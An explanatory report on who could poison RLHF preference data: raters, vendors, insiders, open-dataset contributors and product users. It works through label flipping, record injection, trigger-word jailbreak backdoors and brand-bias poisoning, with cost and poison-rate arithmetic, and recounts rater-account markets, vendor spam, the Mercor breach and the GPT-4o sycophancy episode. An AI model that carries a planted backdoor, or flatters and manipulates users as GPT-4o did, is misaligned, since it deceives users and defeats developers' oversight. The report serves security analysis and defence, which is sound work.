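# Who Could Realistically Poison RLHF Preference Data

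## How preference data is made and how it can be poisoned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to give answers that people rate highly. A large language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web, but that alone does not make it a good assistant. So developers usually fine-tune it on example conversations, then show people pairs of its answers, ask which is better, and use those judgements to train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. These judgements are the preference data. Anyone who can insert false judgements has some influence over how the finished chatbot behaves. Security researchers call doing this deliberately "poisoning". How much influence a person has depends on their role in the process.

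### One preference pair, from prompt to chatbot

A preference pair starts with a prompt, such as "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" The developer's model produces two responses, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. In response A, the advice is to blot the stain, then use cold water and a little mild detergent. In response B, the advice is a hot wash with bleach, which would ruin the wool. A rater (a person paid to compare responses, usually as a contractor) reads both and marks A as better. The record of the prompt, both responses and the rater's label is one preference pair.

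The details vary between developers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, an open preference dataset that anyone may download and train on. The same worker wrote the message to the model and chose which of two responses to continue the conversation with. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated all the others as either-or choices, so a rater who slightly favours A and one who thinks B is dangerous produce the same record.

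In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine responses at once. They then split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36.

The pairs go into a second model, the reward model, which developers train to score responses as people would. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer at the end that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives from it the loss for one pair, that is, the penalty that training tries to make small:

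`loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)`

Here `r_chosen` is the reward model's score for the response the rater marked as better, and `r_rejected` is its score for the other one. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying σ to the score difference gives the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's label. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss is close to 0 when the model gave the label a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same loss as scores of 1 and −1.

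Suppose the reward model, partway through training, scores answer A two points above answer B. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the model in effect predicts that 88% of raters would pick A. Bai and colleagues found that such predictions matched raters' real choices very closely for reward models trained on helpfulness data alone. With the correct label, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If someone flips the label, so that B, the bleach answer, counts as chosen, the difference becomes −2, σ(−2) is about 0.12, and the loss rises to about 2.13.

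The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label moves the model. Here the slope is one minus the probability the model assigns to the label, so it is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the flipped one. The flipped label therefore pulls the two scores together about seven times as hard as a correct label pushes them apart. This pull gets stronger as the reward model becomes more confident in the correct label.

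A flipped label has less effect as the gap between the two scores narrows, though, and at a gap of zero, flipped and correct labels move the scores by the same amount. If attackers flip one label in ten on pairs like this and the other nine are correct, training settles at a gap of log 9, about 2.2, and the bleach answer still scores lower. By this simple arithmetic, an attacker who wants to reverse the outcome on ordinary prompts has to outnumber the honest raters there or find prompts that honest raters never see.

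The last step carries the preferences into the chatbot itself, and there are three common ways to do it.

In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the chatbot answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the chatbot drifted far from the model it started as, to limit how much it exploited flaws in the reward model.

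In best-of-N training, the chatbot produces N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers per prompt and ran this loop three times.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Its loss keeps the Bradley–Terry form, but a response's score is now the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the chatbot and its probability under the starting model, times a constant. DPO therefore also responds most strongly to pairs where the chatbot's current ranking contradicts the label, including pairs whose labels have been flipped.

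In PPO and best-of-N training, a false label can affect the chatbot only by first changing the reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that a malicious rater can't control the labels in the later stage, because the reward model does the scoring. DPO skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that methods that score answers by a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is correct, use no outside preference labels and so can't be poisoned by false ones.

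### What counts as poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Poisoning of preference data takes two main forms. A label flip marks the worse response as the better one and leaves the text unchanged, as in the bleach example. Record injection adds or rewrites whole preference pairs, including the text of the responses. For example, an attacker could add a pair in which the chosen answer recommends a particular brand of stain remover.

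*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker interferes with the training procedure itself. It also observes that almost all of the literature is about inserting or substituting material, and that researchers have hardly studied deletion. This gap matters for preference data because removing the pairs that teach a chatbot to refuse something leaves no false label to find.

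The size of an attack can be measured by its poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, or its poison count, the number of poisoned records. A rate is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected 3,500 pairs into a dataset of about 349,000 pairs built from Reddit votes, for a poison rate of 1%. They also fine-tuned the chatbot on a much smaller set of preferred answers from the same source, where their 2,000 planted answers made up 5.1%. A count can overstate an attack's influence. Reversing one of Ouyang and colleagues' nine-way rankings would flip 36 pairs, but their loss averages over all the pairs from one prompt, so the 36 together weigh about as much as a single comparison.

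If a poisoning attack's success depends on the proportion of data poisoned, the attacker needs more poisoned samples as the dataset grows, but not if it depends on the absolute number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that success depended on the absolute number, with 250 documents enough to compromise models of very different sizes. The experiments covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Results could differ for preference pairs, where the attacker is contradicting honest judgements instead of just adding text.

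### What an attacker might be after

One aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen word or feature, called the trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, the attacker wants a chatbot that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies whenever the prompt contains a secret word. This helps an attacker who is outnumbered, because honest raters have no reason to use the word, so almost none of their labels directly compete with the attacker's on prompts that contain it. The attack is also hard to spot, since ordinary testing never triggers the behaviour. But a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger, so the attacker or a customer of the attacker also needs access to the finished chatbot.

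Another aim is a steady bias with no trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a chatbot to mention an entity such as Coca-Cola more often and speak of it favourably, and they suggest that marketing teams could have a motive to do this. Such a bias reaches every user without further effort, but it has to compete with honest labels on similar prompts, and anyone who thinks to ask about the brand can see the result.

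The crudest aim is general damage: a chatbot that is simply worse. NIST's term is availability poisoning. It warns that label flipping may need a large percentage of the data to achieve this, and that developers can usually detect such attacks because the standard performance measures drop. It is hard to see who would pay for that, apart from a saboteur. (A bored rater who clicks at random to finish sooner does a little of the same damage without meaning to.)

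### Five powers

Whether somebody can pursue any of these aims depends on what they are able to touch. Five powers matter most.

1. Choosing prompts. A trigger has to get into the training prompts somehow, and this is the direct route.
2. Writing responses. Without this power, an attacker can only pick between whatever the model happens to offer, and if neither response mentions the brand, no label will promote it.
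3. Setting labels. This is the power to flip, and every rater has it over the pairs they judge.
4. Choosing which records in the whole dataset to alter. A rater sees only their own queue of tasks, while someone with the full dataset can look for the records where a change would have the most effect.
5. Changing data after the checks. Second opinions and test questions can catch a bad label at the moment a rater gives it, but they are no help if someone edits the file a week later.

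NIST describes a version of the last power for web data. A publisher may release a dataset as only a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace the pages that the publisher originally looked at. A preference dataset that includes its full text does not have this weakness, but someone with write access to the file could replace the text in much the same way.

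An attacker may have some of these powers without the others. Rando and Tramèr's malicious rater chooses prompts and sets labels, but cannot write responses or access the rest of the dataset. As they note, a developer could split even those two powers by having one person write the prompt and another judge the responses. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset. This attacker cannot create new comparisons, as a rater who writes prompts can, but is much stronger in one respect, because picking the most damaging flips requires a view of the whole dataset, which no single rater has.

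### Five possible attackers

Contract raters are paid to compare responses. Their choices become the labels, and in some projects they also write the prompts. Labeling vendors recruit raters and sell their judgements to AI developers. They deliver the data in batches (weekly, in Lambert's account of a typical contract), so they can handle every record before the developer sees it. Insiders are employees of the developer with legitimate access to the data or the training code, which may let them make changes after all the checks have run. Contributors to open preference datasets can write entire records, including the responses, but they depend on a developer choosing to train on them. Product users chat with a deployed system and rate its answers, with a thumbs-up or by picking one of two responses. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies what they might do with that feedback.

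A dishonest vendor poses a different problem from an honest vendor that an outsider has broken into. The dishonest vendor decides who gets which tasks, knows its own quality rules and writes the quality reports, so the customer can't rely much on those reports to detect misconduct. An intruder at an honest vendor may be able to alter finished files without involving any raters, but the vendor wants to catch the intruder, and its staff and logs can help the developer investigate. Contract penalties might deter a dishonest vendor, but they don't deter an outside intruder.

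Whether an attacker could get into a position is also a separate question from what they could do once there. *The Alignment Illusion (2025)*, which describes an attack on image generators, assumes access to the rating workforce and states that this access cannot be verified. Souly and colleagues likewise write that adversaries might be able to infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but that the practical feasibility of this is less well studied than that of tampering with the public web.

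## What developers disclose about who supplies the data

Developers' own papers are the best evidence of who has had access to preference data. Most of the detailed ones date from 2021 to 2023, when a few dozen contractors did most of the labeling and some had a great deal of freedom. AI models have since taken over much of the judging, at least where developers describe it, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots have published less and less about the people who still do it.

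### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

Bai and colleagues began by inviting US-based workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They then closely reviewed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and picked those who had sophisticated and varied conversations with the model. They expected people who write well to judge well too, and writing was easier to check than labels. They hired more people on Upwork, a site for freelancers, after similarly light vetting. About 30 "select" workers from the two sites got regular high-priority tasks. A wider pool of MTurk workers mostly did red-teaming, trying to provoke the model into harmful answers.

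Workers did not have to show that their labels were accurate. When the researchers compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs, the two matched about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With that much honest disagreement, one false label would hardly have stood out.

The dataset has two parts. For the helpfulness part, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful response. For the harmlessness part, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the *more harmful* response, which then counts as the worse one in training. This second task called for ugly or bizarre prompts, so a malicious rater's odd prompts would have been hard to spot.

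In the last phase of collection, Upwork workers could edit one of the model's responses as well as choose prompts and set labels. Anthropic's team stored the edited version as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of a block of 22,000 pairs, a small part of the dataset. But a worker who edited a response could write the prompt, write the winning response and set the label in the same record. This is record injection, which the malicious rater in Rando and Tramèr's scenario can't do.

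### The rater pools at OpenAI and Meta

For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the labeling vendor Scale AI. Applicants took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted potentially harmful answers. Those who passed agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

These contractors set the labels but had less say over the prompts than Anthropic's raters did. They wrote prompts for the first version of the model, but after that most prompts came from customers who typed them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts, and the researchers accepted at most 200 from any one user ID, so a single account could supply no more than 0.6% of them.

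A few raters can supply far more of the data than the average share per rater suggests. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, reports that 56 contractors supplied the data, ten from Upwork and 46 from the vendor Surge AI. The top five contractors provided around half of the data.

Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 1,418,091 comparisons made by Meta's own raters, who, like Anthropic's, wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found no figure for the number of Llama 2 raters and nothing about their backgrounds. Meta described a multi-step entry test covering writing skills and sensitive topics, but Chalkidis couldn't tell whether it applied to the people who compared responses or only to those who wrote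 example answers.

### What a rater's attack would cost

Money is hardly an obstacle for a rater, because the developer pays the same for false labels as for honest ones. At the 5% poison rate from Rando and Tramèr's backdoor experiment, an attacker would need 2,125 poisoned pairs in a set of 42,500, which is about the size of HH-RLHF's main block of harmlessness data. At an assumed five minutes per pair, that would take about 177 hours, or four and a half weeks of full-time work.

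Five minutes is a reasonable guess. In a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2025, the average conversation and two responses total about 6,000 characters, which take roughly four minutes to read. The hourly rate is harder to estimate. Bai and colleagues aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, says Scale AI bases its raters' pay on the project, the skills it needs and the local cost of living. At an assumed $20 an hour, the attacker would *earn* about $3,500 from the 177 hours.

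In a dataset of a million pairs, 5% is 50,000 pairs. These take 4,167 hours, or about two years of full-time work, for which the developer would pay the attacker about $83,000. The attack is slow, but the attacker doesn't have to spend any money.

The real limit is how much of the work one person gets. Suppose 40 raters, as many as Ouyang and colleagues hired, share the pairs equally:

| Size of dataset | Pairs needed for 5% | Hours needed | Pairs each of 40 raters judges | Most that one rater can poison |
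| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42,500 | 2,125 | 177 | about 1,060 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 4,167 | 25,000 | 2.5% |

In both cases, a rater who falsifies every label they are assigned reaches only half of the target. Two raters could reach it by falsifying all of their labels, and four could reach it by falsifying half of theirs.

Real pools divide the work less equally than this, which helps an attacker who labels many pairs. About 20 workers produced 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each. Their share of the harmlessness pairs may have been smaller, since the wider pool did more of that work. WebGPT's top five contractors averaged 10% each, so a contractor with that share could have poisoned 5% of the data while labeling half of their pairs honestly.

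The answer also changes completely if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records rather than the rate. If 250 poisoned pairs were enough, as 250 documents were in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, supplying them would take about 21 hours, and almost any regular rater in the 2021 and 2022 pools could have done it.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to someone who can edit the finished file. A vendor or an insider could change 50,000 labels with a short script, and the main drawback for them would be the risk of getting caught.

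### More raters, and vendors with large shares

NVIDIA has made the fullest recent disclosure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 samples, each with a conversation and two possible responses. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions rated the samples. Three to five raters independently compared the responses in each sample on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice.

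If the work had been spread evenly, each person would have given only 20 to 30 ratings. The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat, and 17 models wrote the responses, so the raters had little control over anything but their ratings. For each label, Wang and colleagues averaged the three ratings that agreed best, and they threw out the sample if even those three were far apart. One dishonest rater would therefore have had very little influence on a label.

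A single rater could hardly flip a label but could get a sample removed. Raters could mark a sample as having no valid response, and Wang and colleagues removed every sample that even one rater had marked this way. This matters little here because each person rated so few samples, but it would matter more in a pool of 40 raters.

Spreading the work over thousands of raters does not reduce the vendor's share of the data. Scale AI recruited and managed the raters for the general, science and coding samples, which make up 32,413 of the 40,476 samples (80%). A second vendor, Translated, handled the rest, which were in languages other than English. By comparison, the most prolific individuals in the older datasets contributed about 4% to 10%.

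Wang and colleagues also noticed that Scale AI's raters tended to give firm verdicts ("better"), while Translated's more often hedged ("slightly better"). They suggest that Scale AI may train its raters, deliberately or not, to commit themselves, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the responses differed less. If the first explanation is right, a vendor's ordinary training habits can unintentionally shift tens of thousands of labels, and a malicious vendor could use training to shift them on purpose.

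In some recent projects, raters do more than label responses. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, describes annotators who held conversations of 4 to 10 turns with several models, selected the continuation they preferred, and wrote a better answer themselves when the models' answers were inadequate. These annotators could therefore choose prompts, set labels and write responses. The project's platforms also logged annotators' activity automatically and kept earlier versions of the data, which would help trace a bad record back to a person.

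### Labels made by AI

Several open projects now use AI models to decide which response is better. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set of language models released with their training data. Its preference set for ordinary chat has 259,786 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). In 124,942 of these pairs (48%), no person or AI judge compared the responses. A large model (Qwen3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba) wrote the chosen response and a very small one from the same family wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better. An AI judge labelled most of the rest. Tulu 3, an earlier open model, used only OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge its preference data. GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the chosen one.

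A contract rater has no access to a pipeline like this. Its developers depend instead on the companies that made the judge and the response-writing models. There is some evidence that a judge's preferences carry over to the models trained on its verdicts. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examines which brands models pick when asked to choose one. Preference training moved Tulu 3's picks towards the brands GPT-4o favours by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. Yet the training pairs hardly ever mention those brands. In the similar Olmo 3 data, the chosen answer names the brand that the model ends up picking in 3 of 260,000 pairs. The interval is wide, indirect associations elsewhere in the data could be part of the cause, and nobody planted this preference. Still, the result suggests that someone who controlled a judge could influence the models trained on its verdicts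 and leave little evidence that a text search would find.

Human labels can also affect a chatbot indirectly, through the model that scores its answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs, of which about 50,000 came from two human-rated datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The team generated further pairs with models, for example by having a stronger model write a bad answer and a weaker one write a good answer. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers used an AI judge that reasons about two responses before scoring them, and they trained it by the method developed for HelpSteer3. In this design, a fairly small set of human ratings shapes the judge, which then scores every answer the chatbot produces during training. A false human label has to influence the judge before it can affect the chatbot, but it could then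 affect every score the judge gives.

It is unclear how far the leading commercial developers have replaced human annotators with models. Chalkidis quotes Meta's report on Llama 3 as saying that "most of our training data is model-generated". The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents in Chalkidis's survey, for GPT-5 and Claude 4, don't explain how the companies use human preference data, or whether they use it at all for a given step. But people still do some of the work. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mentions "data work platforms" that manage workers whose tasks include selecting preferred outputs. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, directly or through vendors.

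### What it means to contribute to an open dataset

Anyone can download HH-RLHF, but readers have never been able to add to it as they can to Wikipedia. Who counts as a contributor depends on how a false record would get into the copy a developer trains on.

The original crowdworkers could poison the data only while it was being collected, but their work was later used outside Anthropic. Meta's team first used HH-RLHF and other open datasets while it collected its own ratings, then kept them because it saw no harm from them. It included all 43,966 of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs in the training data for Llama 2's safety reward model. A dishonest worker on Anthropic's project could therefore have influenced Meta's chatbot, even though Meta never hired, screened or paid that person.

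Other people publish altered copies. Google Dataset Search lists several versions of HH-RLHF on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, under names such as "rm-hh-rlhf" and "hh-rlhf-h4". Reformatting a dataset for convenience is normal, and there is no reason to suspect these copies. But the listing's only description of "hh-rlhf-h4" is "More Information needed", so a developer would have to compare the files to learn what had changed. Someone who publishes a copy can rewrite, add or delete any record in it, but the difficulty is getting a developer to choose it over the original.

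Mixtures of preference datasets are harder to check. Wang and colleagues describe two popular ones, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, which combine several existing datasets, some labeled by humans and some by AI. A developer who trains on a mixture relies on everyone who contributed to any of the datasets in it.

Finally, someone could change the original dataset. Anthropic hosts it on its own Hugging Face and GitHub accounts, so an attacker would need write access to one of those accounts or the approval of someone who has it. In practice, that means an insider at Anthropic or an intruder with an insider's credentials. Developers who had already downloaded the data would still have a clean copy and could use it to spot the change.

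Some datasets take contributions from the public. Volunteers built Open Assistant, released in 2023, which Wang and colleagues count among the early datasets with limited quality controls. Votes can also serve as labels. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's answers, accounts for 1,038,480 of the 2.9 million comparisons that Meta's team lists for Llama 2, more than a third, though it had less weight in the actual training mix. One member of the public can ask a question, write an answer and vote on such a site without applying for a job. Some of Anthropic's Upwork workers had the same three powers.

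Visitors to LMArena, a public website, type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports training on a subset of a published collection of about 140,000 of these votes, along with HelpSteer3 and artificial safety data, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reuses this blend. An anonymous visitor can therefore supply both a prompt and a label to a commercial developer, but cannot control whether a particular vote ends up in the published collection or in the subset NVIDIA picked.

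### Product users and the GPT-4o episode

The clearest public case of user ratings changing a major chatbot involved no attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

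OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It said that the company uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models, and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and said that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings. OpenAI's researchers believed that this signal, combined with other changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

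The two accounts leave it unclear whether OpenAI had trained on thumbs-up ratings before. The first reads as if the practice were routine, while the second presents the signal as an addition. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took it to be the company's first use of such a reward and called including thumbs-up data at all "risky".

Users also influenced whether the update went out. Before a launch, OpenAI shows a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use it. These users liked the new GPT-4o. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update.

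This shows that ordinary ratings can reach the reward signal of one of the world's most widely used chatbots, and that a bad effect can get past the checks before release. It is weaker evidence that a hostile group could do the same, because the April shift came from a liking for agreeable answers that very many users shared. With 500 million weekly users, an attacker's few hundred accounts would be a tiny fraction of those asking about everyday topics, but could be a much larger fraction of those asking about a rare one. How much influence that would give the attacker depends on facts missing from OpenAI's two accounts of the change, such as how many people rate answers, how much their ratings count, and whether there is a limit per user account.

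OpenAI capped InstructGPT prompts at 200 per user ID, so limiting each user's contribution is possible. It also told Playground customers in a recurring notice that it might train on their data. Such notices and data policies establish what a company is allowed to do with feedback, but not whether the company trains on it or how much weight it receives. The GPT-4o accounts are unusual in addressing those questions even partly.

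### What remains undisclosed

Chalkidis checked each model family's documentation for answers to ten questions, such as who the annotators are, how much data they produced and how the developer filters it, and graded the answers from 0 (nothing) to 4 (complete). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave detailed answers, and only for their early models. Google's documentation for Gemini had no information on the volume of preference data or on any filtering, and Alibaba's for Qwen had none on how the company hires or prepares annotators. Of the five developers, only Anthropic had published its preference data.

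*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest in a series that scores AI companies on openness, reports that every company assessed in 2023 was opaque about both data labor and feedback mechanisms. In 2024, several clarified that they used no human labor to create training data. If that statement covers preference labels, contract raters can be ruled out as attackers at those companies.

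Chalkidis suggests several reasons for developers' silence: commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, having nothing new to report about human feedback, and the growing use of AI feedback. Security could be another reason, because publishing rater limits and filtering rules would help attackers as well as researchers. A developer that doesn't disclose these protections may therefore still have them.

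The biggest gap in disclosure concerns insiders. Even Chalkidis's ten questions don't cover who inside a company can change preference data after the raters have finished, or whether anyone would notice. Published information is enough to reasonably estimate what a contract rater could do in 2022 and a vendor's share in 2025, but not what an employee with write access to the final training file could do.

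## Incidents at vendors, laboratories and dataset hosts

Past incidents reveal some of what developers leave out about who can reach training data. What people did with their access matters as much as how they got it, because only deliberate alteration of the data is poisoning. Stealing a copy of a dataset leaves the developer's own copy, and the chatbot trained on it, unchanged. Careless work makes the data worse but doesn't push it in a chosen direction. The incidents that became public between 2023 and 2026 include many cases of theft and carelessness and a few in which insiders changed AI systems on purpose, but no confirmed case of someone deliberately falsifying preference data.

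### The market in rater accounts

Someone who doesn't want to apply for rating work under their own name can try to buy another person's account. Two reporters went undercover in this market for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. They focused on Outlier, a platform Scale AI uses to hire raters, though sellers also advertised accounts for CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. The trade exists because Outlier bases pay on local rates, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn far more on an account registered in Europe or North America.

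One seller asked $70 for a European account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After the reporters paid, the seller asked for another $30, which they also paid, and then another $50. They stopped paying after $100 and never received an account. Another trader offered access to an Indian account for $25. Few people want Indian accounts because the wages are so low.

These are only asking prices, so they don't prove that $150 buys a working account. If it does, a buyer earning $35 an hour would recover the cost in less than five hours. A bigger problem for the buyer than the price is that the seller may be a scammer.

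An attacker might not have to buy anything, because a malicious rater could be paid to work under someone else's name. The reporters also posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to somebody who would do the work, and six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said that the owner of a Canadian account was already paying 50%. On an account that pays $35 an hour, a 40% share is $14 an hour.

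The market is large, though nobody knows how much of it is real. One trader told the reporters that he prepared ten accounts a day for work, and a WhatsApp group they joined had about 1,000 members. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to "real and fake" accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider flagged the problem.

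If 40 raters divide the work evenly, an attacker who buys two accounts can falsify 5% of the labels. In a pool of 6,400 raters, the size of HelpSteer3's, the same share takes 320 accounts. At $150 each, they would cost $48,000 if every seller delivered and every account stayed open. It looks doubtful that every account would stay open, since a man who said he managed a team of workers complained to AlgorithmWatch's reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

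Someone who buys an Outlier account also can't choose which company they label data for, so a buyer who wants to change a particular chatbot could easily end up working on a different company's. Outlier doesn't reveal its clients, and projects come and go. One worker's Canadian account had no tasks that week, and another worker had used an Italian account until its project disappeared.

AlgorithmWatch found false identities but did not report stolen, degraded or altered training data. The workers its reporters met seemed to want wages, and they had a reason to do the job properly, since one of them said poor work caused most suspensions. But a developer who later finds false labels will struggle to trace them to a person if the account is in someone else's name. The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the tasks. A spokesperson answered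 that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company has further safeguards against fraud, which doesn't establish who does the tasks after signing up.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Inc. magazine reported in June 2025 on internal Scale AI documents about "Bulba Experts", a program that was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled it with what the documents call spam, such as gibberish, incorrect information and text copied from a chatbot. Landymore summarizes the magazine's main findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

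Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people were paid anyway, and that some came back after Scale had caught them. A former manager who reviewed work on Remotasks, another Scale platform, said nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees clients asked for. The manager also recalled that the team assigning workers to projects had sent over 800 spammers at once.

Everyone agrees that workers submitted bad data, but not on whether it reached Google. Scale's spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Inc., as quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers had muddied Google's data. It is also unclear how much of the program consisted of comparing responses, and most of the spam Landymore describes is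 written text.

A spam label does less damage on average than a deliberately poisoned one. Suppose every honest rater would prefer answer A in a pair, but 20% of the labels come from people who click at random. Half of those clicks favour A by chance, so 90% of the labels are still correct. If the same 20% were deliberate flips, only 80% would be correct. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model would learn a score gap between the two answers of about 2.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Random clicking also can't reverse the preference, as a majority of deliberate flips would. Even with 80% of the labels random, A still wins 60 to 40. The effect of written spam is harder to calculate, but wrong answers from hundreds of people with no common purpose are unlikely to train a model towards one chosen behaviour.

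If Inc.'s sources are right, the episode is good evidence that large numbers of unvetted people could get into a major vendor's workforce. It is weaker evidence of how Scale would have coped with an attacker. Gibberish is about the easiest kind of bad work to recognise, and the former manager said there weren't enough people to track down those who submitted it. A careful attacker would be harder to spot, because they would write sensible text and label most pairs honestly. But the spammers had no reason to care which answer won, so the fact that they got paid doesn't show whether they could have changed a model.

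Scale had a second embarrassment the same month, when Business Insider found that it had left confidential training materials for three clients in publicly accessible Google Docs, some of them editable (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). Anyone who could edit a project's rating instructions might shift the labels of every rater who followed them, without changing any preference records. There is no public sign that anyone did this.

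### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits professionals such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI developers. In March 2026, intruders got into its systems in the most serious publicly known breach of a labeling vendor so far. Mercor's own small mistake, shared by a great many other companies, was to use LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the breach to a hacking group called TeamPCP, which first compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Through that attack, the group obtained the credentials of a maintainer of the LiteLLM library, then published two versions of the library containing malware. The malware collected passwords and access keys from the computers it ran on, including keys to cloud accounts and databases.

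In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's own account, Dholakia and Jaff report that the first tainted release came at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its experts on 25 June, Mercor dates the intruder's access to 24–30 March. (If Mercor's dates are right, The Next Web's date of 27 March for the first tainted release must be wrong.) About 40 minutes of exposure therefore led to as much as a week of access to a vendor. This is possible because stolen credentials keep working after the malware is gone, until someone cancels them.

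Mercor confirmed that an intruder downloaded personal information. The other details come from court filings and from the hackers, who had an interest in making the stolen data sound valuable. According to The Next Web, the hackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The exposed records may cover more than 40,000 people. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach compromised datasets belonging to Mercor's customers.

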